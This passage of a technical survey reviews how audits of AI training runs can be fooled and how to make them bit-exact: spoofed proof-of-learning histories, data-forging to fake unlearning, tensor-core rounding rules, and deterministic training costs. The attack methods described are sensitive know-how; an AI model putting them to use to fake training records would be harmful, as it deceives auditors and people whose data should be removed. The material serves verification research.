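Here W is the logged snapshot, W′ is the recomputed one, and the bars denote the distance between them over all the weights. The tolerance δ must be larger than the noise between honest recomputations and far smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. The proposal argued from experiments that faking a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

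Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, disputed this with an attack that adjusts data points until they appear to produce invented snapshots. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the attack worked only when the auditor chose loose settings. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, it needed 100 training steps between snapshots and a tolerance of 0.1, and it no longer converged when they made both ten times smaller.

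Fang and colleagues then found a simpler weakness, which no fixed δ removes. Let g be the change in the weights according to the log and g′ the change that the auditor recomputes. If both are shorter than δ/2, then

‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖ < δ

whatever directions they point in. Someone who has stolen a finished model can therefore present a history in which the weights creep from a random start to the stolen values in tiny steps. The data in the log can be random. Fang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.008, measured in units of the distance between two separately trained models. Covering one such unit takes only a little over 250 tiny steps, and an honest run in their experiments had about 78,000 steps. The false histories passed for two image networks (ResNet-20 and ResNet-50) even when the auditor checked every update. Inventing an update cost less than one forward pass.

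A second attack exploited how the original scheme chooses what to check. To save work, the scheme checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data. The attackers supplied five large, genuine updates per pass and invented the rest, so an auditor who checked the five largest always picked the genuine ones. Random spot checks would prevent attackers from controlling which updates are checked, but they would not stop the creeping history, because each of its steps passes the check.

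A better rule makes the tolerance depend on the size of the update:

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, this rule stopped all the attacks known to Fang and colleagues, but it is loose because it lets the two updates point almost 60 degrees apart. Fang and colleagues do not claim that the threshold is optimal, and they leave open whether an adversary could get past even the best possible one. An auditor who knows the declared learning rate has another defence against the creeping history, which needs a rate close to zero.

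### The same weights, explained by different data

The thief in those experiments has only the finished weights. A dishonest trainer also has the real log, and can keep every snapshot while changing the record of which data was used. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) called this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. In their example, a person asks a company to remove their data from a model. The company should retrain without that data, but instead it finds other batches that would have produced nearly the same updates, puts them in the log and leaves the model unchanged.

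Forging is possible because an update depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for two datasets drawn from the same population, the chance of finding a matching batch within any tolerance above zero approaches 1 as batches grow. This happens because larger batches average out the peculiarities of their examples.

In practice, a forgery's success depends on how its error compares with the rounding noise from honest training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured both on four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times that noise in FP32 and FP16, and about 100 times in BF16. An auditor with a well-chosen tolerance would catch all of these forgeries.

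Replacing a single example was much easier. When one example in a BF16 batch of 100 was replaced, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the noise from honest recomputation and sometimes about ten times larger. The other 99 examples hide the substitution, and BF16 makes honest recomputation noisier. For one digit classifier, the honest error rose from about 10⁻⁸ in FP32 to as much as 10⁻⁵ in BF16. An example that the model already predicts well is easy to replace because its gradient is small. Forgeries were poor early in training, when gradients are large, and the forger has to replace the example every time it occurs, including in those early steps.

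Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries would not fool an informed auditor. The evidence supports this for the networks they tested, but it is less reassuring for large language models. These models commonly train in BF16 with very large batches, the conditions under which forgeries came closest to the noise of honest training. We can't tell from these experiments whether someone could swap a single document out of such a run.

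These results also show that the tolerance is hard to choose. An auditor with an RTX 4090 GPU might measure noise of 10⁻⁸ and set the limit there. An honest trainer's results from a Tesla V100 could differ by up to 10⁻⁶ and would fail the check. If the auditor raises the limit a hundredfold to accept those results, forgeries can also differ by a hundred times as much.

### What bit-exact agreement changes

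In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) counted a batch as a forgery only if it reproduced the update exactly. They found conditions, which an auditor can check on a given snapshot, under which no other batch from the data considered could have done so. Every snapshot they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two results are compatible because Thudi and colleagues also counted near matches as forgeries. The difference between a near match and an exact one matters in practice, since small errors grew during training into clearly different final models.

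Their result does not rule out examples invented for the purpose. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that two different single examples with ordinary labels can never give the same gradient. For larger batches, they prove that infinitely many alternatives can exist if

d × b > d₁ × (d + b)

where d is the number of input values, b the batch size and d₁ the width of the first hidden layer. This requires a first layer with fewer units than the batch has examples. Even then, the alternatives they constructed were not valid images, because pixels took values that no image file can hold. They conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible, but they have no proof.

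Making the tolerance smaller already helps a good deal. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study the set of data points whose gradient lies within ε of a target. Under certain regularity conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is a number below d that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance cuts this bound by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A random draw would then almost never hit a forgery. A forger searches deliberately, however, so the result is no proof of safety. Dixit and colleagues expect that forged data would look unusual enough for statistical tests to find.

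If the auditor requires bit-exact agreement, the creeping history fails as soon as the auditor checks an invented step, because random data would have to reproduce every bit of the next snapshot. The cheater can then use only unchecked steps, exact forgeries, and updates that vanish in rounding. If rounding erases every update from a batch, as in the earlier BF16 example without a master copy, the auditor cannot distinguish that batch from another whose updates are all erased, even with a bit-exact check.

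Requiring zero error can reject honest training runs that are recomputed on a different type of GPU. Suliman and colleagues got zero error when they turned on deterministic settings and recomputed on the same type of GPU, but an error of about 10⁻⁶ between two different types. They therefore consider it unrealistic to require zero error in every case, though they accept the requirement for high-stakes cases where the original hardware is available. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites the forging and proof-of-learning attacks as a reason to remove the hardware differences instead of tolerating them.

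### Attacks on fixed-point proofs of training

None of these experiments attacks a fixed-point proof of training by exploiting the difference between the surrogate and native execution. The evidence that such an attack could work is indirect. The backdoored classifiers show that a designer can make the effect of rounding as large as they like, and the false histories show that a fixed tolerance can let through an entire invented run. Akgül and colleagues' proof system for fine-tuning also allows a fixed tolerance. These attacks do not show whether a trainer could steer the permitted errors in a useful direction over many steps.

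A related attack, called forging, works even when the checked arithmetic matches the arithmetic that runs to the last bit. The trainer picks substitute batches whose gradients resemble those of data it was meant to delete, then really trains on them. A proof of the arithmetic is valid because the trainer performed every step, yet the influence of the deleted data persists. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving in zero knowledge that a trainer has removed someone's data, proposes defences against two known ways of finding such substitutes. More generally, an auditor can limit the trainer's choice by fixing the random order of the data before training begins.

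## Laboratory measurements of how GPUs round and add

Valpey and colleagues (2025) point out that NVIDIA's documentation leaves details of the rounding inside tensor cores unspecified. A bit-exact check depends on those details. Researchers recover them by giving a tensor core numbers whose sum depends on one hidden detail, then inferring that detail from the result.

### Probing a tensor core with chosen numbers

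Hawkeye, a system built by Badash and colleagues, tests how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add: Ampere (such as the A100), Ada Lovelace (the L40S) and Hopper (the H100). Its tests call the chip's multiply instruction directly, without a software library, on tiles of 16 by 16 entries. Each output entry is the sum of 16 products and an accumulator, which holds the running total from earlier tiles. The researchers set most inputs to zero to control which of these 17 numbers affect the sum.

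They first confirmed that the products are exact. Squaring the FP16 number 2047 gives 4,190,209, which is far outside the range of FP16, and the tensor core returned it without error. Any loss must therefore happen during the addition.

To find which of the 17 numbers (the accumulator and 16 products) the chip adds together, they filled a subset with values of about a million (2²⁰) in magnitude that sum to zero, and set the rest to about a millionth (2⁻²⁰). Then they repeated the sum with zeros in the subset. If the chip adds the subset separately, the large values cancel before the small ones are added, and both runs return the same bits. If the chip adds a small value in the same step as large ones, the small value is lost and the results differ. On Ampere, the only subset of more than one number that gave matching results was the accumulator and the first eight products. The chip adds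 those nine numbers together, then adds the last eight products to the result. Hopper adds all 17 numbers at once.

To add a group of numbers at once, the chip finds the largest exponent and shifts the mantissas of the other numbers right until all the exponents match. It then adds the mantissas as integers, which is exact, and converts the total to FP32. Unlike in a chain of ordinary additions, the order of the numbers within a group therefore doesn't affect the result, but any bits lost in the shift are left out of the sum.

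How much survives the shift depends on the internal precision. The researchers added 1, −1 and a small power of two, which they kept halving until the result was wrong. On Ampere the smallest survivor was 2⁻²⁴. FP32 keeps 23 binary places after the point, so Ampere keeps one more, and Hopper keeps two more. (Badash and colleagues call Ampere's format a 24-bit significand including the leading 1, but a 2⁻²⁴ next to a 1 needs 24 places after the point.)

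The same arrangement shows what happens to bits that don't fit. With 1 and −1 in place, the smallest unit on Ampere is 2⁻²⁴, and the third product can be a fraction of that unit.

| Third product | In units of 2⁻²⁴ | Ampere's result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁵ | 0.5 | 0 | Rounding up |
| −2⁻²⁵ | −0.5 | 0 | Rounding down |
| 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ | 1.5 | 2⁻²⁴ | Rounding to nearest, ties to even |
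| 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶ | 0.75 | 0 | Any rounding to nearest |

Only truncation fits all four results.

Another test checked whether the chip normalises products, shifting them back into the form 1.m, before adding them. The product 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, or 10.01 in binary, which has two digits before the point. Normalising it before the addition would raise the exponent by one and double the smallest unit to 2⁻²³, so a term of 2⁻²⁴ would be lost. The researchers added 2.25, −2.25 and 2⁻²⁴ and got 2⁻²⁴, which shows that Ampere does not normalise products before adding them.

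Subnormal inputs behave in a similar way. The FP16 number 2⁻²⁴ is subnormal, so it has an effective exponent of −14 and leading zeros in its mantissa. Multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives 2⁻¹⁰, but the tensor core keeps the leading zeros and treats the product's exponent as 0, so it aligns the other products as if this one were about 1. By that rule, a product of 2⁻²⁵ in the same sum is lost on Ampere, although FP32 could represent their sum exactly.

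In the last test, the researchers examined how the GPU converts the total to FP32. They used a product of 2.25 × 2²⁴, a size at which FP32 numbers are 4 apart. Adding 3 left it unchanged, and adding −1 lowered it. Rounding to nearest would have raised it in the first case and left it unchanged in the second. Because both totals are positive, these results are consistent with either truncation or rounding down, but the two can be distinguished using random inputs with negative totals.

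Ampere adds BF16 products by the same procedure, but BF16's wider range causes complications at its extremes. Within a group of eight, the total can exceed the largest FP32 number if other members bring it back down. Between the two groups, the chip converts the total to FP32, so a total that is still too large becomes infinity. The exponent used for alignment never falls below −132 on Ampere or −133 on Hopper, so very small products lose bits even when they aren't being added to anything large.

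Badash and colleagues turned these rules into an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It reproduced 100,000 random tile multiplications bit for bit in tests across the three architectures and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. They also report a perfect match for multiplications of 4096 by 4096 matrices. Each one takes the emulator 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, whereas an A100 at peak speed would need less than half a millisecond. They compared the emulator with their own GPU programs, which issue the multiply instruction in a known order. They have not yet run a whole model through the emulator, and they note that convolutions and attention need more reverse engineering.

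### Three products with three answers

Suppose a dot product has only three nonzero products: 1, −1 and 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000009). The exact sum is 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴.

A processor that adds in FP32, one number at a time with rounding to nearest even, gets this answer if it adds 1 and −1 first.

If the GPU adds 1 and the small number first, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³, because FP32 numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart and the small number is three quarters of that gap. Adding −1 then leaves 2⁻²³, which is a third too large. If it adds −1 and the small number first, the exact sum is halfway between two FP32 numbers and the tie rounds to −1 + 2⁻²³. Adding 1 then leaves 2⁻²³ again.

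An Ampere tensor core aligns all three at once, drops the half unit that doesn't fit and returns 2⁻²⁴, a third too little.

No order of ordinary FP32 additions produces the Ampere result, so an auditor who tried every accumulation order on a standard processor would still fail to match an honest trainer's result. To match it, the auditor needs to know the internal precision and the truncation rule as well as the order.

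### Independent checks and a dispute about rounding

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, studied eleven GPUs, from the 2017 V100 to the Blackwell-generation B200. They built an initial model from targeted tests like Hawkeye's, compared it with the hardware on millions of random inputs, and corrected it wherever the results differed. For FP16 and BF16, they found the same grouping, precision, truncation and exponent limits (−132 and −133) as Badash and colleagues.

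The comparison also shows that an auditor can't predict a V100's sum from the values of the products alone. The sum 2.25 + 2⁻²³ + 2⁻²³ comes out as 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but as 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25.

Badash and colleagues write that their method only requires knowing which GPU ran the computation. Khattak and Mikaitis's measurements contradict this for FP8 on Hopper, where the arithmetic also depends on the multiply instruction, so a trainer who declares only "FP8 on an H100" hasn't specified which arithmetic the chip performed. One instruction converts the FP8 inputs to FP16, assigns the 32 products alternately to two groups, and adds the accumulator at the end with rounding to nearest even. Another uses the chip's native FP8 circuits, which add all 32 products and the accumulator together but keep only 13 binary places.

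Valpey and colleagues instead used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. They wrote the candidate rules for tensor cores as formulas and had the solver look for inputs on which two candidates give different results. Running such an input on the real chip eliminates at least one candidate. The solver can also prove that two formulas agree on every input, which testing can't do, but it can't prove that the chip follows either formula. It can also be slow; Khattak and Mikaitis object that its running time has no upper limit, and Valpey and colleagues stopped theirs after six hours.

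They also disputed earlier reports that tensor cores round towards zero, arguing that the hardware follows no IEEE rounding mode. Their example is 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰. Rounding the exact result towards zero gives 2 − 2⁻²³, the next FP32 number below 2. A tensor core returns 2 because it discards the 2⁻⁴⁰ during alignment, before the subtraction.

Rounding to nearest would also give 2 here, but for the sum 1 + 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ it gives 1 + 2⁻²³, while an Ampere tensor core gives 1. Rounding up doesn't match the tensor core on this second sum either, and rounding down doesn't match it on the first, so no single IEEE rounding mode, applied to the exact sum, produces both results.

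The disagreement is mostly about what "rounding" refers to. Each term loses its extra bits by truncation when it is shifted into alignment, as Badash and colleagues and Khattak and Mikaitis say. Valpey and colleagues are right about the instruction as a whole, because truncating each term before adding is not the same as truncating the sum. A circuit for this arithmetic must therefore truncate each aligned term separately. The dispute does not extend to 64-bit floating-point arithmetic on tensor cores, which Khattak and Mikaitis found to be fully IEEE-compliant.

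### Blackwell and AMD

For 16-bit inputs, the Blackwell B200 behaves exactly like the H100. Its native FP8 circuits are more precise, with 25 binary places instead of the H100's 13. When adding to a value of 1, the H100's FP8 circuits lose anything smaller than about 0.0001. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds the same change and links the Hopper generation's low FP8 precision to earlier reports of worse training accuracy.

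Xie and colleagues modelled every floating-point matrix instruction on ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD, and tested each with over a million random sets of matrices. To find the accumulation order, they set one of the numbers to be added to a huge X, another to −X, and all the rest to the same tiny y. Every y that the chip adds before X and −X cancel is lost, so dividing the output by y gives the number of terms added afterwards. Repeating this with X and −X in different positions reveals the whole order.

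*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) examines three generations of AMD hardware, each with a different design. The MI100 adds small groups exactly and rounds once. The MI250 adds in pairs, rounds to FP32 after each addition, and replaces subnormal numbers with zero. The MI300X truncates its products to 24 places, much as Ampere does, but adds the accumulator afterwards under separate rules.

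The table gives the rules for FP16 inputs. The last column shows their result for the earlier example, where the first three products are 1, −1 and 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ and the accumulator is zero.

| GPU | Products per group | Precision while adding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 places | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 places | 2⁻²⁴ |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 places | 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ |
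| AMD MI100 | 4 | Exact | 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ |
| AMD MI250 | 4, in pairs | FP32 after each addition | 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 places | 2⁻²⁴ |

On the MI250, the result also depends on the terms' positions. If the −1 and the small product swap places, the chip first adds 1 and the small product, and gets 2⁻²³ at the end.

When the MI300X aligns the accumulator with the products, it rounds down, towards minus infinity. Reversing the sign of every input can therefore change the magnitude of the result. For example, given a product of 1 and an accumulator of 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, it returns 1, but with both signs reversed it returns −(1 + 2⁻²³). Xie and colleagues warn that this asymmetry can bias results, and note that AMD reduced the problem for FP8 by modifying the rounding.

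Independent measurements of AMD chips have also exposed mistakes in published descriptions. Xie and colleagues' paper gives 31 binary places for one alignment step on the MI300X, but Khattak and colleagues measured 32. The code Xie and colleagues released also uses 32, so the error is only in their paper. An earlier study reported three extra bits of precision on the MI100, where Khattak and colleagues found exact addition. An auditor should therefore rely on code tested against the hardware rather than on a written specification.

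None of these studies covers Google's TPUs, which also train large models. An auditor of a TPU run would need similar measurements of those chips.

### How a library divides the work

These models describe one instruction, which handles 16 or 32 products. A dot product in a large AI model has thousands, which a software library divides among instructions. On NVIDIA GPUs that library is usually cuBLAS, which is closed source. It selects a method based on the matrix shapes, so the same row of numbers can give different bits in a larger batch. NVIDIA guarantees identical bits only within the same library version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units.

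*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what cuBLAS does. It summarises each method in a descriptor, a short record of every choice that affects the bits of the result. The descriptor includes the number of products per instruction, whether an instruction's result is rounded an extra time when it enters the accumulator, and whether a leftover short piece comes first or last. It omits the size of the output tile that each group of threads handles, because tile size affects speed but not the order of addition for any single entry.

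The descriptor's most important entries concern split-K, a method that cuts a long dot product into parts and gives the parts to different groups of threads. A second program then adds the partial sums. The entries record where the cuts fall, the number format in which the library stores the partial sums, and the format in which it adds them.

The researchers used large numbers that cancel to find where the library split a dot product into parts. In one test on a GB300, a Blackwell GPU, the dot product had 576 terms. They put 2⁻¹⁵ in position 0, 1024 and −1024 in positions m and m + 1, and zeros everywhere else, then varied m. For m from 1 to 191 the output was 0, because adding 1024 rounded away the small number before −1024 was added. At m = 192 the small number remained in the output, which showed that the pair was now in another part and cancelled there. At m = 383 the output was 0 again,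 because 1024 and −1024 were on opposite sides of a second split and were added together only when the library merged the parts. The library had therefore split the 576 terms into three parts of 192.

One descriptor covers every shape for which cuBLAS makes the same choice, and the number of choices is finite. Yang and colleagues compiled tables of these descriptors for three GPUs and two generations of the library, then wrote their own multiplication programs in Triton, a language for GPU code. On the GB300, they tested 110,813 random FP16 shapes with ten sets of inputs each, and their outputs matched cuBLAS's in every byte for 110,753 of them.

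The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS. For one dot product of 8,648 terms, the library works in steps of 64 terms and divides them among nine groups of threads. Each group gets exactly 15 of the 135 whole steps, and no group gets the eight terms left over. If every input is 1, cuBLAS returns 8,640 instead of 8,648. The bug appears only with one of the library's algorithms, which PyTorch's ordinary multiplication function does not use. The affected shapes differ between library versions. Among 12,282 shapes on a GB300, one version met the conditions for the bug on 193 and another on 309, with no overlap.

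The bug illustrates what native execution means. If it affects an honest trainer's run, the mathematically correct answer won't match the trainer's record bit for bit. The auditor has to reproduce the mistake, which requires the exact library version as well as the GPU model.

Matching the bits reduces speed somewhat. On multiplications above 5 billion operations, the bit-exact programs ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed, depending on the type of layer. Triton programs from PyTorch's compiler, which could add in any order, reached 61% to 88%, so most of the loss comes from replacing cuBLAS rather than from fixing the order of addition. Yang and colleagues also combined each multiplication with the operation that follows it. These combined programs ran at 95% to 168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate program. The gain comes from starting one program instead of two, since start-up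 took 82% of the baseline's time, and it would shrink for larger multiplications.

To recompute a cuBLAS multiplication without an NVIDIA GPU, an auditor would need both this reconstruction and the chip models. Yang and colleagues assume that the sum inside one instruction is exact, which Khattak and Mikaitis's measurements contradict. The error does not affect Yang and colleagues' tests, because their programs run on the same tensor cores as cuBLAS and so truncate in the same way, but it would give wrong bits on an ordinary processor. Khattak and Mikaitis's software reproduces the instruction but does not try to follow how cuBLAS divides the work.

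### Exponentials and fused attention

A training step also computes exponentials, mainly in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention programs commonly calculate powers of 2 instead of powers of e because the GPU has an instruction for approximate powers of 2. They use the identity e^x = 2^(x·log₂e) and include the constant log₂e in an earlier multiplication. An ordinary processor's exponential function can differ from the GPU's result in the last bit, so the auditor has to reproduce the GPU's approximation. Badash and colleagues point to the sass-math library, which reproduces such functions on ordinary processors.

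The order of operations in attention is harder to pin down. For each token, attention calculates a score s for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up vectors v in proportion to the weights. A fused program does all this in one pass, a block of tokens at a time. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running output O. If a new block raises the maximum to m′, the update is

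O′ = 2^(m − m′) × O + Σ 2^(s − m′) × v

where the sum runs over the block. The program updates the sum of the weights in the same way and divides by it at the end. In exact arithmetic the block size makes no difference, because each rescaling undoes the previous one. In floating point, each rescaling can round every entry of O. A row of 4,096 tokens goes through 64 updates with blocks of 64, and 32 with blocks of 128.

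Yang and colleagues list other choices that affect the bits. The program rounds the weights to a short format such as BF16 before multiplying them by v. If each token can attend only to earlier ones, the number of rows processed together also changes where the blocks fall. This analysis is theoretical, and they haven't reconstructed an attention program, but their tests show how much these choices matter. They compiled an FP16 matrix multiplication in 6,304 configurations and got the same bits from all of them, whereas an attention program compiled in 2,720 configurations produced 266 different sets of bits. A trainer therefore has to declare the configuration of its attention program, which automatic tuning software often picks at run time.

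### How many tests would justify trust

Nobody can test a tensor core on every input. Khattak and Mikaitis calculate that a dot product of 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers has on the order of 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, even without the accumulator. The exponential function, by contrast, takes a single FP32 number, so an auditor with the right GPU could check all of its about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

A small set of targeted tests would be enough to characterize a tensor core if researchers already knew every feature the hardware might have, but such tests can miss a feature that nobody thought of. To measure this risk, Khattak and Mikaitis compared a model built only from their earlier targeted tests with real GPUs on 100,000 random inputs of each kind.

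| Inputs | Accumulator | Mismatches on A100 | Mismatches on H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, up to 128 in size | Up to 128 | 15.5% | 13% |
| BF16, up to 32,768 | Up to 32,768 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| BF16, up to 2⁻⁷⁰ | 0 | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| BF16, up to 2⁻⁶⁵ | Up to 2⁻¹²⁶ | 0% | 0% |

The high rates in the first two rows came largely from unnormalised products, which the earlier tests had missed. Any random test would have revealed a problem. The exponent limit was much harder to detect. On the H100 it caused two mismatches in 100,000, so another sample of that size would miss it about one time in seven. The inputs in the last row never triggered it. Khattak and Mikaitis investigated it only after a user of their software reported a discrepancy.

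If N independent random tests produce no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Khattak and Mikaitis's largest test of BF16 produced no mismatch on 100 million inputs, which puts the rate below 3 in 100 million. But one multiplication of two 4096 by 4096 matrices contains about 4.3 billion sums of 16 products, so a rate just under that limit would still allow about 130 mismatches. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and gradients in a real run can be much smaller than typical random numbers.

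Random testing alone therefore can't justify trusting a model for a whole training run. The simplicity of the recovered designs is a better reason to trust it. Khattak and Mikaitis point out that truncation removes many special cases, because bits beyond a fixed position can't affect the result, so an unknown feature is less likely to have gone unnoticed. Agreement between separate teams is further evidence, especially on an obscure detail such as the exponent limit. I find this convincing for 16-bit formats on Ampere and Hopper, where several groups have arrived at the same rules, and less so for FP8, where the rules vary with the instruction.

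An auditor can strengthen the evidence by testing the model on numbers from the declared run instead of random ones. If the model's result for an entry differs from the trainer's record, the auditor can run that one dot product on a real GPU of the declared type to avoid blaming an honest trainer for a flaw in the model.

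## Run-to-run differences in training and the cost of removing them

An auditor with a perfect model of the tensor core still can't predict the result of a training step without knowing how thousands of threads and GPUs combined their partial sums. By default, how they combine them depends partly on timing, so even the trainer may get different weights when repeating a run. Trainers can remove this variation, but doing so increases running time by anywhere from a few percent to several times.

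### Three kinds of difference

People use "nondeterminism" for several effects that have different causes and remedies.

| What changes between two runs | Why the bits differ | What makes them agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish | A fixed order of addition |
| Batch size, library version or number of GPUs | The software splits the sums differently | The same settings, or an order that doesn't depend on them |
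| Type of chip | Tensor cores group and truncate differently | The same chip, an emulator, or sums that need no rounding |

Only the first row is nondeterminism in the strict sense. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how often it occurs when trained language models run on standard software. With the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and split across GPUs held fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on A100 cards rented from two different companies. Some models with weights compressed to integers did give different bits, which Cankaya traced to a single program that used atomic additions.

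Adding other texts to the batch usually changed the results for the first text, but changing the content of those other texts never did. An auditor therefore needs to know only how many other texts there were, which the trainer can log as one integer per forward pass.

Those results cover inference. Training adds a backward pass, where atomic additions are common, and fixing the random seed does not remove them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a 2026 fine-tuning study, reports in its appendix on run records that training with a fixed seed was not bit-reproducible, while training in the framework's deterministic mode was, with no extra overhead at that small scale. The deterministic runs diverged from the default ones within the first steps, so a trainer has to use deterministic mode from the start rather than turn it on when an auditor arrives.

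### Atomic additions in the attention backward pass

Attention computes three matrices from the tokens, called queries, keys and values, and the backward pass computes a gradient for each. An H100 GPU splits this work among 132 processing units. In the widely used FlashAttention programs, each unit takes a block of keys and values and goes through all the queries. Each unit can add up the gradients for its own keys and values without data from the others, but the gradient for a query needs a contribution from every unit.

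The fast method has all the units add their contributions to the same place in memory with atomic additions. An atomic addition reads a number, adds to it and writes it back without interference from other threads, so no contribution gets lost. The order of the additions depends on which unit finishes first, which can vary with memory delays, clock speed and temperature. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same backward pass ten times on random BF16 inputs. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged 0.00049 with the causal mask that language models use, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. In deterministic mode, the deviation was exactly zero.

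FlashAttention-3 achieves this by making the units take turns in a fixed order, which can reduce the throughput of the backward pass by as much as 37.9%. Much of the loss comes from poor scheduling. If every unit starts with the same block of queries, they all finish it at about the same time and have to queue to add their contributions. DASH has each unit start at a different block. With four units and four blocks of queries, and no mask, the schedule looks like this:

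| Time slot | Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
| 2 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 0 |
| 3 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 0 | Block 1 |
| 4 | Block 3 | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |

No two units work on the same block at the same time, and each block receives its contributions in a fixed order. For block 0, the order is units 0, 3, 2 and 1.

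A causal mask makes the work uneven, because early keys matter to many later queries and late keys to few. With n units and n blocks, the busiest unit has n blocks to process and the idlest has one. Let c be the time to compute a block and r the time to add its contribution. In a simplified model, the FlashAttention-3 schedule takes about n(c + r) for each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side). DASH pairs long tasks with short ones and takes

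(n + 1)(c + r) / 2

which is almost half as long when n is large. On real H800 GPUs, the speedup was at most 1.28 times. The model treats signals between units as free, but they take 200 to more than 500 clock cycles. The balanced schedule also needs more registers, the GPU's fastest memory, and with large attention heads it lost to a simpler method that just processes the queries in reverse order.

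For a whole transformer block, the average speedup was about 5%, which Qiang and colleagues say matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. These gains are relative to the slow deterministic mode. Even if the largest speedup applied to the largest slowdown, the backward pass would run at only about 79% of its normal speed. DASH and FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode add the contributions in different orders, so a trainer has to declare which schedule it used.

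### The cost for a whole training step

The attention backward pass is only part of a training step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured complete steps for Llama 7B on eight H100s in one machine, with and without determinism.

| Sequence length (tokens) | Normal step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
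| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

They chose deterministic settings for each operation instead of using PyTorch's general determinism switch. The settings were FlashAttention-2's deterministic backward pass, fixed cuBLAS algorithms, and a communication mode that adds values in a fixed order. Matrix multiplication accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of the slowdown, and communication for almost none.

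Qiang and colleagues explain why matrix multiplication can be made deterministic with little overhead. Its results vary between identical runs only if several groups of threads share one dot product, as in split-K. The large batches used in training produce enough separate outputs to keep the whole GPU busy, so the software rarely needs to split a dot product.

Determinism slows attention more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that it slows the backward pass of attention by 23% to 82%, depending on the sequence length. The work in attention grows with the square of the sequence length, while the work in the rest of the step grows linearly, so the 8.2% figure could be higher for models trained on longer texts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a deterministic backward pass with less than 5% overhead at 8,000 tokens or more as an open problem.

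### Sums across GPUs

The benchmark used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores a slice of the weights and processes different examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients so that each has the total for its own slice. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, can compute these sums deterministically at nearly full speed.

Large runs often also use tensor parallelism, which divides individual matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a machine. If eight GPUs share a long dot product, each computes an eighth of it, and an operation called all-reduce adds the eight partial sums and gives every GPU the total. This happens in every layer. If the order in which the partial sums are added varies, the bits that enter the next operation can change.

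Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that NCCL's fast mode for all-reduce, which uses the switch connecting the GPUs, was not deterministic within a machine for BF16 messages above 128 MB. Of the two deterministic alternatives, adding along a tree of GPUs reduced bandwidth by 64%, and passing partial sums around a ring with a single group of threads reduced it by 89%. Between two machines, all-reduce was deterministic by default at every size tested, from 32 MB to 1,024 MB.

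Whether a run exceeds the limit depends on how many tokens the GPUs process together. In a model with 405 billion parameters, each token has 16,384 two-byte BF16 activations at a layer boundary. The activations for 2,048 tokens take up 67 MB, well below the limit, but those for 8,192 tokens take up 268 MB. Splitting a large message into smaller pieces might preserve determinism, but that would need testing.

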